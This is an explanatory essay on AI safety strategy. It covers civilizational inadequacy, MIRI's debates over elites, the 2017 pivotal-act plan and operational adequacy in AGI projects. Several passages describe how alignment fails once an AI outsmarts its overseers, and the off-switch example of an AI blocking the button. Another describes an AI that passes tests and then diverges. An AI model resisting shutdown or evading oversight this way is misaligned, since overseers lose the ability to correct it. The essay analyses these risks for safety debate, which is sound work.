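# How beliefs about civilizational adequacy shape the choice between governance and unilateral strategies for AI safety

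## What civilizational adequacy means and why it bears on strategy

Civilizational adequacy is how reliably a society's institutions notice serious problems and deal with them well enough and in time. When that reliability is low, writers speak of civilizational inadequacy, in which hospitals, ministries, universities or companies leave a serious problem unsolved even though some people already understand it and know the remedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, explained the idea most fully in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

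People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI decide where to put their effort partly based on what they expect others to do. If they trust governments to see the danger and restrain it in time, helping governments is a good use of a career or a grant. If they expect governments to fail, a plan that needs no government's consent starts to look better, even if it is risky.

### Why capable people leave an obvious good undone

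In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book, Yudkowsky (2017) starts by explaining why society is extremely good at pricing the shares of large companies against one another over the next few months. Firms pay clever people large sums to find pricing errors, those people learn quickly whether they were right, and no central authority can veto the correction. An outsider who thinks he has spotted an error in these prices is therefore probably wrong.

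People run into trouble when they apply this inference where those conditions don't hold. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), Scott Alexander applies it to mass transit. If American cities could have better transit, some entrepreneur would have built it and grown rich on the fares, so the existing trains and buses must be the best that can be run at a profit. Alexander compares this argument to a proof that God is good, which then has to be reconciled with a world that seems full of evil.

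Yudkowsky asks what the people in each part of society compete for. In his simplified model, academics compete for citations and grantmakers for prestige, so academics take every easy citation, while a cheap way to save lives can go unused for decades. His technical sense of adequacy is therefore relative to a goal and a price. If somebody has already taken every obvious chance to save 10,000 lives for $100,000, that part of society is adequate at saving lives at that price, though it may be quite inadequate at other goals or prices. One reader of the book objected that any civilization looks inadequate beside an imaginary one with forty more IQ points. That objection is fair, and it is a reason to name the goal and the price whenever calling a society inadequate.

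He sorts the causes of inadequacy under three heads:

- **The people who decide don't gain.** The governors of a central bank get no bonus when the national economy grows by a trillion dollars.
- **Knowledge doesn't reach the people who decide.** Someone may know the answer, but the official can't tell that person from the five hundred others who want his ear. An honest seller of a used car has the same difficulty with a wary buyer.
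- **No one can move alone.** Everybody would do better if all changed together, but whoever changes first loses by it. Buyers and sellers might all prefer a classified-ads site with user ratings to Craigslist, yet the first seller to switch finds no buyers there.

Economists call the last situation a Nash equilibrium, in which each person is making their best move given what the others are doing. Yudkowsky puts the most weight on this situation.

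Yudkowsky's central example is the intravenous feed given to babies who can't digest food. Since 1961 the standard feed has used soybean oil, which provides very little of the omega-3 fat the body builds tissue from. He takes his figures from a popular health book by Jaminet and Jaminet. Of 42 babies who received fish oil after soybean oil had damaged their livers, 3 died and 1 needed a liver transplant (9 percent in total). Of 49 who received soybean oil, 12 died and 6 needed a transplant (37 percent). Yet in 2012 only one hospital in the United States, Boston Children's, could provide the fish-oil feed, and the law forbade its sale across state lines.

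A large trial might have settled the matter, but researchers and funders had little to gain from one, because academic prestige goes mostly to whoever discovers something, not to whoever confirms it. A journal editor who began to demand confirmation would have lost the best papers to rival journals, and a university that stopped caring about the famous journals would have hired weaker people. Each was acting sensibly given what the others did. The public was no help either, because few people can follow the biochemistry and a true alarm sounds much like the false ones they hear every day. Even a conclusive trial might have changed little in hospitals. Doctors might not have heard of it, and since most American hospitals publish no figures on patient outcomes, a hospital that kept the old feed would not have lost patients to other hospitals.

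The clinical numbers are small and second-hand, and although Yudkowsky finds the chain of incentives plausible, no measurements support it. The example does show that a bad result can occur without anyone being malicious or foolish.

It also matters how many parts of a system are broken. If researchers chase citations but funders want to save lives, one researcher who cares more about lives can get funding for the most neglected project and do it. If funders chase prestige as well, the altruistic researcher finds no money, an altruistic funder finds no qualified researcher, and the project stays undone. Yudkowsky concludes from this that anyone short of a billionaire tends to fail against a grossly inadequate system.

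Individuals can sometimes work around inadequate institutions. Yudkowsky's wife suffered from severe winter depression, and the standard treatment, a small bright lamp, had failed. He searched for studies of much stronger light, found none, and spent about $600 on 130 LED bulbs for their home. Her symptoms mostly lifted that winter. He needed nobody's permission and did not expect to change medicine.

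The book's other main case is the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought the bank was creating far too little money, and he reports that when new leadership reversed the policy, real output grew by 2.3 percent after a period of decline. Matthew Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* disputes that the benefits were that stark. Readers have since argued over how much of the thesis rested on this example. Probably not much of it did, because the thesis is only that nobody should be surprised when a committee of experts gets something badly wrong with trillions of dollars at stake, not that any given committee will. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that a person who sees the same brokenness everywhere might as well be blind. So the book doesn't justify a general assumption that governments will fail at AI, and someone who expects them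 to fail has to show which incentives would cause it.

### Seeing the danger, acting on it, and acting in time

The word "adequate" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether institutions will see the danger, whether they will act on it, and whether they will do enough soon enough.

Yudkowsky says that the Japanese government saw the mistake and pressed the bank to correct it, but the bank refused for years. American hospitals did eventually act on infections from central lines, the tubes they run into large veins. Yudkowsky used to cite these infections as his standard case of medical failure, because they killed 60,000 American patients a year and a five-item checklist that included hand-washing could prevent at least half of the infections. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions and infections had fallen by 43 percent nationwide.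 A great many patients died before hospitals acted, and whether the response was adequate depends on how much the delay counts.

With AI, even a good response may be useless if it comes late. Hospitals could learn from one year's infections and do better the next, but no one could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Two people can therefore agree that governments usually cope with problems eventually and still disagree about whether they will cope with AI in time.

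Inaction can also come from differing values rather than incompetence. Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, starts from the premise that basically nobody wants the world to end. If people end it anyway, he argues, it will be because they were not good enough at collective action, at steering their institutions, or at working out what is true. A society with enough of these skills, possibly a high level, could largely rid itself of dangers of its own making. But Douglas also grants that some disagreements are about values. Some people would accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI if it brought medical advances soon enough to save them or their families. A government that listens to them and regulates lightly may see the danger clearly but weigh it differently, and better information won't change that.

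### The feared catastrophe and two kinds of plan

The AI systems at issue do not yet exist or, on some accounts, are only now arriving. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans. Alignment means getting such a system to pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 plenty of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. He asks whether he should have concluded from academics' silence that there was no useful work to do, and he uses his theory of inadequacy to argue that he should not have.

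The fear is that somebody will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how this might go in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, a public question thread. Alignment methods that fail will typically work until the system can outsmart the people overseeing it. From then on its behaviour is mostly unconstrained, and humans have effectively lost control.

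Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with civilizational inadequacy, did not treat it as the main source of the danger. In the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous participant asked him whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or from social difficulties. He answered that it was technical, and that even with a vastly better social situation "everybody still dies". In his view, a more competent society would still face an engineering problem that nobody knows how to solve, though presumably it would be better placed to stop and wait.

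A governance strategy works through laws, regulators, standards, or agreements between companies or states. Examples include a licence requirement for the largest AI systems and a treaty that limits them. Such a strategy has the great advantage of binding the careless as well as the careful, but it requires many people to see the danger, agree on a response and keep to it. In *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, Yudkowsky discusses traditions that last because each participant expects the others to keep to them, and he treats investors and startups as a simpler version of voters and politicians. If the resemblance holds, a legislature could be full of members who privately worry about AI but say nothing because each thinks the others would find the subject absurd.

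A unilateral strategy is a plan in which one team, company or state acts to secure safety without waiting for others to agree. The LED bulbs are a small example, but they had to work in only one home, whereas a danger that any well-funded laboratory might create has to be stopped everywhere. Planners have therefore looked for something a small group could do locally that would protect the whole world. The best-known candidate is the "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Unilateral plans also have a trust problem, because people have to rely on the competence and good faith of one organization, whose members face incentives of their own.

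An actor can combine the two kinds of plan. For example, a company may adopt strict rules for itself while it lobbies for a law that would hold its competitors to them. But money, staff and political credit used for one are mostly unavailable for the other.

### The 2022 list of questions

In late 2021 and early 2022, MIRI published a series of chat logs in which its researchers argued with people from other groups about how hard alignment would be and how AI would develop. The series ran to nearly 200,000 words by one reader's count. MIRI's index of the logs lists *Inadequate Equilibria* among the background reading. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced an open discussion for the first days of March on LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky started, with Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah to answer questions.

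Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum and posts there as Raemon, used the thread to raise something he thought the logs had left implicit. A major crux about AI strategy, he wrote, seemed to run through the question of whether civilization is generally adequate. A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed. Arnold added that he suspected "civilizational adequacy" of being a technical term and that he meant something broader, so he put it as whether civilization generally behaves sensibly. To make that less vague he asked:

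- Will the major AI organizations realize that AI could end the world, and will they have any process at all for handling that? (He added afterwards: how sufficient are those processes?)
- Will government regulation and policy do more good than harm in preventing an existential catastrophe?
- How quickly will people in AI take up a promising advance, whether it makes systems more capable or safer?
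- How many intelligent, sensible people are thinking about AGI: one, ten, a thousand, a hundred thousand?
- What is your gut feeling about civilization in general, about the AI world, and about the parts of government that deal with AGI?

He then asked people what new facts would change their minds, what in their own history had led them to these views, and what the reason would probably be if they turned out to be deeply wrong. Anyone who found the questions ill-formed could substitute better ones.

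The list is good for drawing people out, particularly because it elicits gut feelings, which probably influence these disputes more than anyone's model of incentives does. It has gaps as a test of adequacy. It covers whether companies will notice the danger and, in the afterthought, whether their response will suffice. On government, it covers only whether intervention will help on balance, not whether it will come in time. It also omits whether rival states could make an agreement and keep it, which a treaty would require.

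Shah answered each question but said that disagreements about how intelligence works seemed far more important to him. Arnold replied that maybe the most important question was whether any of this was a crux, and that he should have included it from the start.

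## The 2013 dispute over whether elites would handle AI

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It originally aimed to build a safe, self-improving AI itself because it believed someone had to, but it spent most of its early years on other work, such as strategy, community building and teaching people to reason better. Other groups gradually took over those jobs, and in 2013 MIRI turned to technical research.

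All this made sense only if nobody else was going to deal with the problem. In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked whether the world could trust its elite decision-makers to handle human-level AI, and whatever came after it, without the special efforts that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought necessary.

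### Muehlhauser's question and the answers

Muehlhauser had four reasons for concern. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many people who had believed AI was just around the corner hadn't taken safety very seriously. Elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. And AI might arrive suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

He also set out a case for hope, which he did not endorse and whose basic structure he credited to Carl Shulman:

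- **Elites will act if they see AI coming.** They dealt with asteroid risk and spend heavily on climate change. Even a selfish leader has reason to avoid an AI that would kill him too.
- **They will see it coming.** Performance in vision, speech and games has mostly improved smoothly, and new ideas often take years of tweaking before they work well.
- **What they do will be enough.** Leaders can find the best experts by crude signs such as Nobel prizes, and early AI systems can help solve the safety problems of later ones.

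Muehlhauser doubted all three steps in the argument that elites would handle AI. He thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, put the chance that AI would come without visible signals above 10 percent, and expected the safety measures to fall short. The argument needs all three steps to hold, and if each independently had an 80 percent chance, all three would hold only about half the time.

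In June 2013 he followed up with *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions that he warned was not representative. His own answer to whether elites would handle AI was "probably not". Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expected elites to scramble at the last minute to slow AI down and find ways to control it, probably too late to matter.

The economist James Miller explained why elites might fail even if they understood the danger. Suppose the American and Chinese militaries could each build superhuman AI quickly or slowly, and building it quickly was more likely to destroy the world. Each might still hurry, because going slowly while the other hurried would mean losing everything. Companies have a similar problem, which Miller illustrated with a racehorse. The horse will probably lose, and if she does, the world ends. A gambler who knows this bets everything on her, because his money will matter only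 if she wins. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but did not explain why.

The optimists thought the incentives favored avoiding an AI disaster. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, pointed out that somebody would have profited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first, whereas nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. Paul Christiano expected people to meet control problems in order of difficulty, so that by the time they faced a dangerous one they would have solved others that were only slightly easier. Like the middle link of the case for hope, his argument depends on the trouble arriving gradually and visibly.

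The reply that drew the most argument came from Jonah Sinick, who had worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was surprised by how well people had averted bad outcomes, such as by using only two nuclear weapons in war when more than 10,000 existed. He also thought that powerful people tended to be the most rational, and that this tendency would grow. Other readers answered that the Cuban missile crisis could easily have turned into a war, that early warning systems had raised false alarms, and that low-ranking officers had helped keep the peace by withholding reports from their superiors. One reader added that if a nuclear war had happened, nobody would be around to reflect on it. Sinick accepted that there had been close calls but rejected the last point, because most nuclear wars would have left plenty of survivors.

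The nuclear record does seem to be some evidence for Sinick's view. It is weaker evidence about AI, though, because fear of retaliation deters leaders from launching missiles, while companies expect to gain customers by releasing stronger AI. Sinick also said that the arguments about AI risk were no harder to follow than those about global warming, where he blamed slow progress mainly on misaligned incentives. That comparison fits awkwardly with optimism about elites, since it is a case where they understood a problem and still did too little.

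He concluded from his optimism that if elites were going to do about as well as possible anyway, extra effort by worried outsiders could not reduce the danger by much. This didn't mean the risk was low, since people might do everything one could hope for and still fail eventually.

### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three critics of MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of GiveWell, who had called the meeting; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral biophysicist there who would later lead the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky began by admitting that the three often complained to each other about what MIRI was doing without really knowing what it was or why. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript, edited and paraphrased for clarity, so it is a better guide to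 the participants' positions than to their exact words.

Yudkowsky opened with the premise that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own". ("Friendly AI" was his name for what people now call aligned AI.) He didn't particularly expect civilization to start handling it, so the mission was to "just go do it". The strategy was to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems, and to find the money to pay them.

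The premise that civilization is neglecting a problem doesn't by itself lead to that plan, since one could also try to end the neglect. Yudkowsky's case for the plan also relied on a technical claim, that safety has to be built in from the beginning. He knew of no technique that could turn a powerful AI built out of arbitrary parts into a Friendly one. He therefore thought it would be useless to hand a stack of results to an AGI project 30 years later, when it was about to destroy the world. He thought the work had to happen inside a project that had cared about safety from the start, far more than any existing project did. That project did not have to be "in MIRI's basement", but the community he was gathering was there to do research rather than to influence other people.

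Muehlhauser agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody else would make technical progress, but he also thought that technical work attracted more capable people than strategy research did, won more respect from academics, and would teach MIRI things about strategy that nobody could learn by theorizing alone. His case for technical research therefore depended less than Yudkowsky's on pessimism about civilization.

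### Whether outsiders would listen

In the list of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published alongside the transcript, Karnofsky and Amodei hold that it is relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues and do something useful about them, while Yudkowsky holds that it is hard.

Yudkowsky had in mind Leo Szilard, the physicist who tried to make people take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Szilard had to win over a reluctant Enrico Fermi and then Albert Einstein, whose letter reached President Roosevelt and got his attention. Yudkowsky thought that would not happen today. Amodei countered that the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and got $100 million, though he conceded when pressed that it had taken more than one letter. He added that NASA takes asteroids seriously, and that the Pentagon's research agency had once declined to fund synthetic biology because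 of safety concerns.

Even the Roosevelt story is more complicated than Yudkowsky made it sound. After his 2013 posts, Muehlhauser kept collecting evidence about elites, mostly from audiobooks, and he picked out a passage from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. Roosevelt did demand action, and his aide arranged a meeting with officials, but when the physicists asked for some money for experiments, the Army's representative launched into a tirade.

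Yudkowsky ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology, and AI. He thought governments stopped understanding them somewhere between engineered viruses and nanotechnology. He guessed that well-known AI researchers could get $100 million from politicians by saying the country needed AI to fend off terrorists, but thought it would be harder to explain Friendly AI to them. On this view, a government can recognize that AI is powerful before it recognizes that AI is dangerous. This claim is more specific and easier to check than the claim that governments are generally incompetent.

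He also said much of his strategy came from watching Foresight, an institute that promoted nanotechnology, try to engage academics and fail. Amodei thought Foresight had been wrong, because the heat that tiny computers give off made them much less worrying than it supposed, and he was not convinced by its proposals for getting around this. If he was right about the physics, the academics who ignored Foresight were doing their job, and the episode is little evidence of how they would treat a sound warning.

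Three months later, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarized, Steinhardt suggested to Muehlhauser that MIRI's bigger problem in persuading other researchers might be distance in culture and communication. He said he would talk to them about the harm that badly engineered systems had done and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems, then ask how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser said he had once drafted a piece along those lines, but some people weren't excited about the framing.

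### Whether academics could do the work

Karnofsky granted that academics pick their problems somewhat randomly, but he thought this was their main shortcoming. If somebody could get good academics working on Friendly AI for any reason, he thought, many of them would do it well. Yudkowsky replied that they lacked about five other things. The one he could name was the habit of attacking your own ideas, which computer security trains into people. He kept meeting people who invented a scheme for safe AI and never asked how it would fail. Early on, he had thrown away about ten of his own before settling on one that also turned out to be bad.

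Yudkowsky's critics had several answers. Steinhardt's adviser yelled at him all the time for not criticizing his own ideas enough, so a field could have this skill even if some of its members lacked it. Karnofsky said that people who take up any new subject casually say stupid things about it, and that they get smarter once the subject gains some standing. Amodei thought the argument was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's evidence about how badly others thought came from Friendly AI, and whether Friendly AI deserved this sort of thinking was part of the dispute.

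Yudkowsky defended his view by saying he had observed that nobody was working on the problem but had no theory of why. He would accept that he was wrong if it came out that the National Security Agency had been running a Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's. Over the previous six years he had become more neutral about the causes of "civilizational incompetence", because he trusted the observation more than any explanation of it. Amodei answered that an observation you can't explain should make you doubt, at least a little, that you are seeing it correctly.

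I think Amodei had the better of this exchange, at least as far as forecasting goes.

 

To predict that nobody will be working on a problem in 30 years, you need to know what is stopping people from working on it, not just that nobody is working on it now. Yudkowsky's account of incentives in *Inadequate Equilibria* came four years later.

The meeting was also a small test of how easily academics would pick up these problems. Amodei thought a plain English explanation was enough, because academics can make a problem precise once they understand it. Yudkowsky believed he had to solve 50 to 80 percent of a problem before he could pass it to anyone. His example was to design an AI that pursues a goal and can rewrite itself, yet doesn't try to remove its own off switch. Steinhardt first proposed a program that halts whenever it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that this was a fact about the machine,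 and that an AI trying to stack red blocks as high as possible would still put its hand between you and the button. After several more rounds, Steinhardt said he understood, and that he'd want to solve other problems first. Although he was bright and willing to listen, he needed a long explanation, as Yudkowsky had predicted, but he understood the problem within part of an afternoon.

Karnofsky's broader objection was that Friendly AI was too hard for a team Yudkowsky had trained himself to have any chance. He thought it needed a large, diverse field like string theory. Yudkowsky would have liked such a field, but he couldn't picture a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI and nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. He estimated that specifying the right goals was only a tenth of the work. The rest was building the other parts of the AI to an unusually rigorous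 standard, and a rival could use that work to build an unsafe AI. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes agreed to hold off on a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, often with the government taking control of it. Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a nonprofit could finish before the rest of the world.

### How far practice was from safe

Karnofsky wanted to leave the hardest problems until researchers had better AI tools and a real system to experiment on. Steinhardt thought ordinary incentives would lead people to solve much of the problem, because they would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down and would have to find ways for it to learn them. Some researchers were already having programs infer a driver's goals from how he drove.

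Yudkowsky said that if he saw a gradual commercial path to the solution, he would set the problem aside. He didn't, because he expected the decisive failures to appear only when the AI became much smarter than its makers. For example, an AI that makes people happy because that is the only way to make them smile will look fine in 10,000 tests, then stop making them happy once it can produce smiles directly. He said that if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could plot on neat charts, he would be "much more optimistic of our civilization handling it well". Much of his pessimism about institutions therefore came from a belief about how AI would develop. Someone who expects small failures first can share his low opinion of governments and still expect them to learn in time.

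When Steinhardt said there was plenty of incentive to get an AI's goals right, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. AI companies already pay people to work on the problem, though they may not be doing enough.

The two sides' most nearly measurable disagreement was about transparency, meaning how well people can see what an AI is doing inside. Yudkowsky said that AI researchers first look for something that works and only then try to understand it, and that they use it anyway if understanding it proves hard. Steinhardt thought that getting a system to work and understanding it went together, because you have to debug a system to make it work. Amodei got Yudkowsky to agree that researchers seemed to care more about transparency than they had 20 or 30 years before, and then suggested that the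 remaining gap wasn't so wide. Yudkowsky compared it to the gap between existing charities and charities designed first to be transparent to GiveWell and only second to be effective. Amodei replied that some charities manage that, but Yudkowsky still considered the gap huge.

Karnofsky didn't think closing the gap would require much fixing of the system. Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky must think either that the system was much less broken than it was, or that changing it would take a hundredth of the effort it really would. Amodei asked whether researchers would need to care twice, ten times or a hundred times as much about transparency. Yudkowsky didn't give a number, but said effort alone wouldn't produce a Friendly AI unless transparency turned out to be easy. He conceded that if the whole problem proved easier than he expected, transparency being easy would be the reason.

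Yudkowsky thought that neural networks had "lost" and that researchers were now happy to have transparent methods. Steinhardt corrected him, saying that neural networks were "the hottest thing around". Today's leading systems are neural networks, and their makers still understand them poorly. So Yudkowsky was wrong about neural networks, but his rule that performance comes first has held up better than Amodei's hope that the trend towards transparency would continue.

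### Predictions about what researchers would accept

Yudkowsky tried to make the idea of civilizational inadequacy testable by predicting how AI researchers would respond to two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an AI can combine great intelligence with any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. He thought MIRI probably couldn't persuade the field of AI of this strongly enough, though success wouldn't greatly surprise him. The second, the fragility of value, is that human values are complicated, and a future that gets 90 percent of them right may still be worth almost nothing. Muehlhauser's example was a future that has everything except consciousness. Yudkowsky predicted flatly that researchers would not accept this second thesis, and Muehlhauser stated the test as whether MIRI could persuade a majority of top AI researchers.

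Amodei said he would be surprised if the whole field didn't agree that a paperclip-making AI was possible, and that most possible AIs would be something like it. Yudkowsky replied that this was mostly the first thesis. He had recently explained his work to someone at MIT, and the conversation had soon turned to how our artificial children would go their own way and make the galaxy wonderful.

These are better predictions than most in this dispute, but a survey would have to ask about them carefully. Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe may be thinking of terrorists or careless companies, so their fear would not show that they accept either thesis. They may also accept the first thesis as a point of logic, as Amodei did, and still think nobody would build such a thing. Even if they accepted both theses, that would not show that anyone would act on the danger.

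### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai was as pessimistic about elites as Yudkowsky, but he rejected Yudkowsky's plan. In late 2025 he returned to the question on LessWrong, arguing that MIRI's plan from around 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI was a mistake even given what people knew at the time.

Wei Dai questioned who would catch the builders' mistakes. Aligning such an AI involves deep philosophical questions, and he thought Yudkowsky had been overconfident about several of them, including whether Yudkowsky had solved the nature of morality. He recalled asking Yudkowsky how anyone would notice his errors if he was the only philosopher on the team. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about everybody else in 2013, saying they did not look hard enough for the flaws in their own schemes.

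A researcher who had joined the field later defended part of the plan. He thought nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided you really knew how to align it. He agreed that plenty of people wrongly trust ciphers they invented themselves, but said an expert can know that a system is secure against certain attacks under stated assumptions.

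Wei Dai answered that cryptographers earn that confidence. Thousands of researchers spend years trying to break a cipher, and the American standards agency runs an open competition before it adopts one. MIRI's plan couldn't have had comparable scrutiny, because it depended on speed and secrecy. He would have been more willing to excuse MIRI if it had said at the time that no one should build AGI, but he couldn't recall it saying so. Even then, he wouldn't have endorsed the argument for building first, since people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless.

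The 2013 transcript softens this picture a little, though Yudkowsky would still have been the judge of when he was sure of his design. He told Karnofsky's group that if he was unsure, he would keep humans involved, and that such a system should be used only to reach a position where he could be surer, not to remake the galaxy at once.

Another participant in the 2025 exchange objected on different grounds, arguing that even the best governance only buys time and that somebody must be doing technical research, since the final solution has to come from it. Wei Dai's objection leaves room for this research because it concerns a small team launching what it has built.

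He and the later researcher ended up agreeing that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident, and that a builder would have to clear a very high bar that nobody yet knows how to clear. The researcher guessed that they still disagreed about how overconfident Yudkowsky had been and how high the bar should stay "in desperate straits".

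## The 2017–2022 plan for a small closed team and a pivotal act

In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that safety work had to happen inside a project that had cared about safety from the start. By 2017 MIRI's staff had a fuller picture of what such a project would look like and what it would have to do with its AI. They did not expect to build that AI themselves, but they hoped to help whoever built the first AGI choose a design that people could understand.

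The staff were partly moved by a change in their view of how soon AGI might arrive. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), they said they now thought AGI somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, though they still thought it could well take longer. Money and talent were flowing into AI, and companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI had openly made AGI their goal. The staff also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best within a few months, without any great new idea.

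If AGI is near, few new organizations will have time to enter the field, so the existing leaders matter more. MIRI therefore spent less time on general outreach to AI researchers and more on OpenAI, DeepMind and a few research groups and funders. It also kept its new exploratory research private, because a result that helped with safety might also help somebody build AGI sooner. Neither decision required a low opinion of governments, although slow institutions have the most trouble meeting a short deadline.

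### The eight steps

That December, MIRI (2017) set out its view of the world's situation in a fundraising appeal. The staff started from a good outcome, asked what was most likely to lead to it, and repeated the question until they reached something people could do now. The table keeps MIRI's order, so the last step is the first one to take. The right-hand column is an attempt to sort the steps by the beliefs behind them, which MIRI did not do.

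| Step, working back from a good future | Main belief behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is, and nobody locks in a version of it too soon. | People know very little yet about what that future would be. |
| 2. A stable period gives people time to gain knowledge and judgment, and to solve alignment in full. | The moral and technical questions are both hard. |
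| 3. Before that, somebody ends the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. | AGI is dangerous and may come within decades. People also choose badly under time pressure. |
| 4. They end it by using some new technology that reduces the risk. | **Distrust of institutions.** Laws and treaties alone will not end the danger. |
| 5. An AGI that works only on limited tasks develops this technology. | Fast progress. AGI will arrive before any other technology that could do the job. |
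| 6. Its developers give that AGI only the abilities the job requires. | Hard alignment. Every extra ability adds another way to fail. |
| 7a. A trustworthy and secure project has a lead over its competitors. | Many would-be builders, together with **distrust of institutions.** Nobody will make the others wait. |
| 7b. The project's developers understand what each part of their system is doing. | Hard alignment. |
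| 8. Leading researchers steer early towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align. | Hard alignment. Most designs would take years to make safe afterwards. |

The fourth step depends most on distrust, and MIRI stated it without arguing for it. If governments could agree to stop work on AGI and enforce the agreement for decades, they would end the acute risk period, or at least suspend it, without needing an AGI. Alignment would be just as hard, but the world would have more time to solve it.

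MIRI's plan depends on combining distrust of governments with the beliefs that alignment is hard and AI progress is fast. Someone who expects nothing of governments but thinks alignment is easy has little reason to insist on a minimal system or an unusually careful project. Someone who distrusts governments but thinks AGI is a century away can wait for better institutions.

The eight steps also don't specify who builds the AGI. MIRI thought the builder might be anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large collaboration between countries.

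Several readers misunderstood the list. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a MIRI staff member explained that it described the course of events that would surprise MIRI least if things went well, not MIRI's own plan of work. Others took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned", as though developers should do a little safety work and then launch. MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer the system for safety and leave out every ability it didn't need.

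The eight steps were a plan only in a loose sense. MIRI also thought that less likely routes to a good outcome deserved some of the world's effort. But it chose its own research to help with the eighth step, and the route it considered most likely depended on one exceptional project.

### What the project would need

MIRI promised to say more about that project but repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing. Yudkowsky had already written a fuller account in November 2017, in a long informal answer to an AI researcher who had asked him what a good project would be like. MIRI released a lightly edited version in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*.

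Operational adequacy means that one AI project is trustworthy, secure and careful enough to rely on. Yudkowsky graded each of its six dimensions as token, improving or adequate, and sometimes added a higher grade:

- **Trustworthy command.** Everyone with control over the project, up to its governing board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board would not object if the technical leaders had a way of erasing the AI ready in case the board decided to give it away. A token version merely keeps power from people who oppose alignment or want an AGI in every household.
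- **Research closure.** The project can keep its discoveries to itself. At the token level a researcher can decline to publish and pay a moderate price for it. At the adequate level everyone agrees with the secrecy, and people learn only what their own work requires.
- **Operational security.** Outsiders can't steal the code. A token effort stops strangers from wandering through the building. In an adequate one, a major government couldn't take the code unnoticed without an unusual effort, the staff have passed screening like that for a security clearance, and the AI runs in a guarded room with no outside network connection.
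- **Commitment to the common good.** At the token level the leaders at least don't talk about how great dictatorship would be with themselves in charge. Adequate leaders aim in the long run at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. In the short run they are humble enough not to do everything that seems to them a good idea.
- **Alignment mindset.** Someone who can invent deep new safety measures leads the technical work, with practically unlimited backing, and everyone expects alignment to be full of hidden traps. At the token level, some of the people in charge vaguely grasp that an AI won't automatically do what the boss wants.
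- **Resources.** The project has the computing power, talent and unpublished ideas to stay ahead of less careful competitors. Yudkowsky called a two-year lead adequate.

The demand for secrecy follows from his expectations about the technology. He thought the project would unavoidably spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet use safely to protect the world. During that time, anyone who had the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. If several governments had copies, they would fear one another, and at least one would probably misjudge the danger. Even a leak of the main ideas might let a rival build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labor.

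A reader of the 2022 release pointed out that neither secrecy nor guards can stop researchers from resigning, joining a competitor and taking what they have learned with them.

### How the existing projects scored

Yudkowsky wrote that in 2017 a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had "literally zero projects they can join".

He thought DeepMind had the best chance because of its strong resources. In his view, it might be possible to save the world if DeepMind sealed off a section of its work, secured that section properly, put trustworthy people in charge of it and somehow acquired an alignment mindset there.

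Yudkowsky placed OpenAI further behind on several dimensions. He thought its safety research was much better than DeepMind's but still of no use for a serious AGI. Elon Musk, who sat on OpenAI's board until February 2018, had apparently wanted to give away superhumanly capable AI. Yudkowsky thought that if Musk could sway a majority of the board, OpenAI failed to reach even the token level on command. If he had had a lot of money and wanted a serious contender out of OpenAI, he would have founded a new organization with the researchers there who could pass screening.

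These grades are one person's judgments from outside the companies, as he acknowledged in places. Unlike most complaints about AI companies, they are specific enough to dispute.

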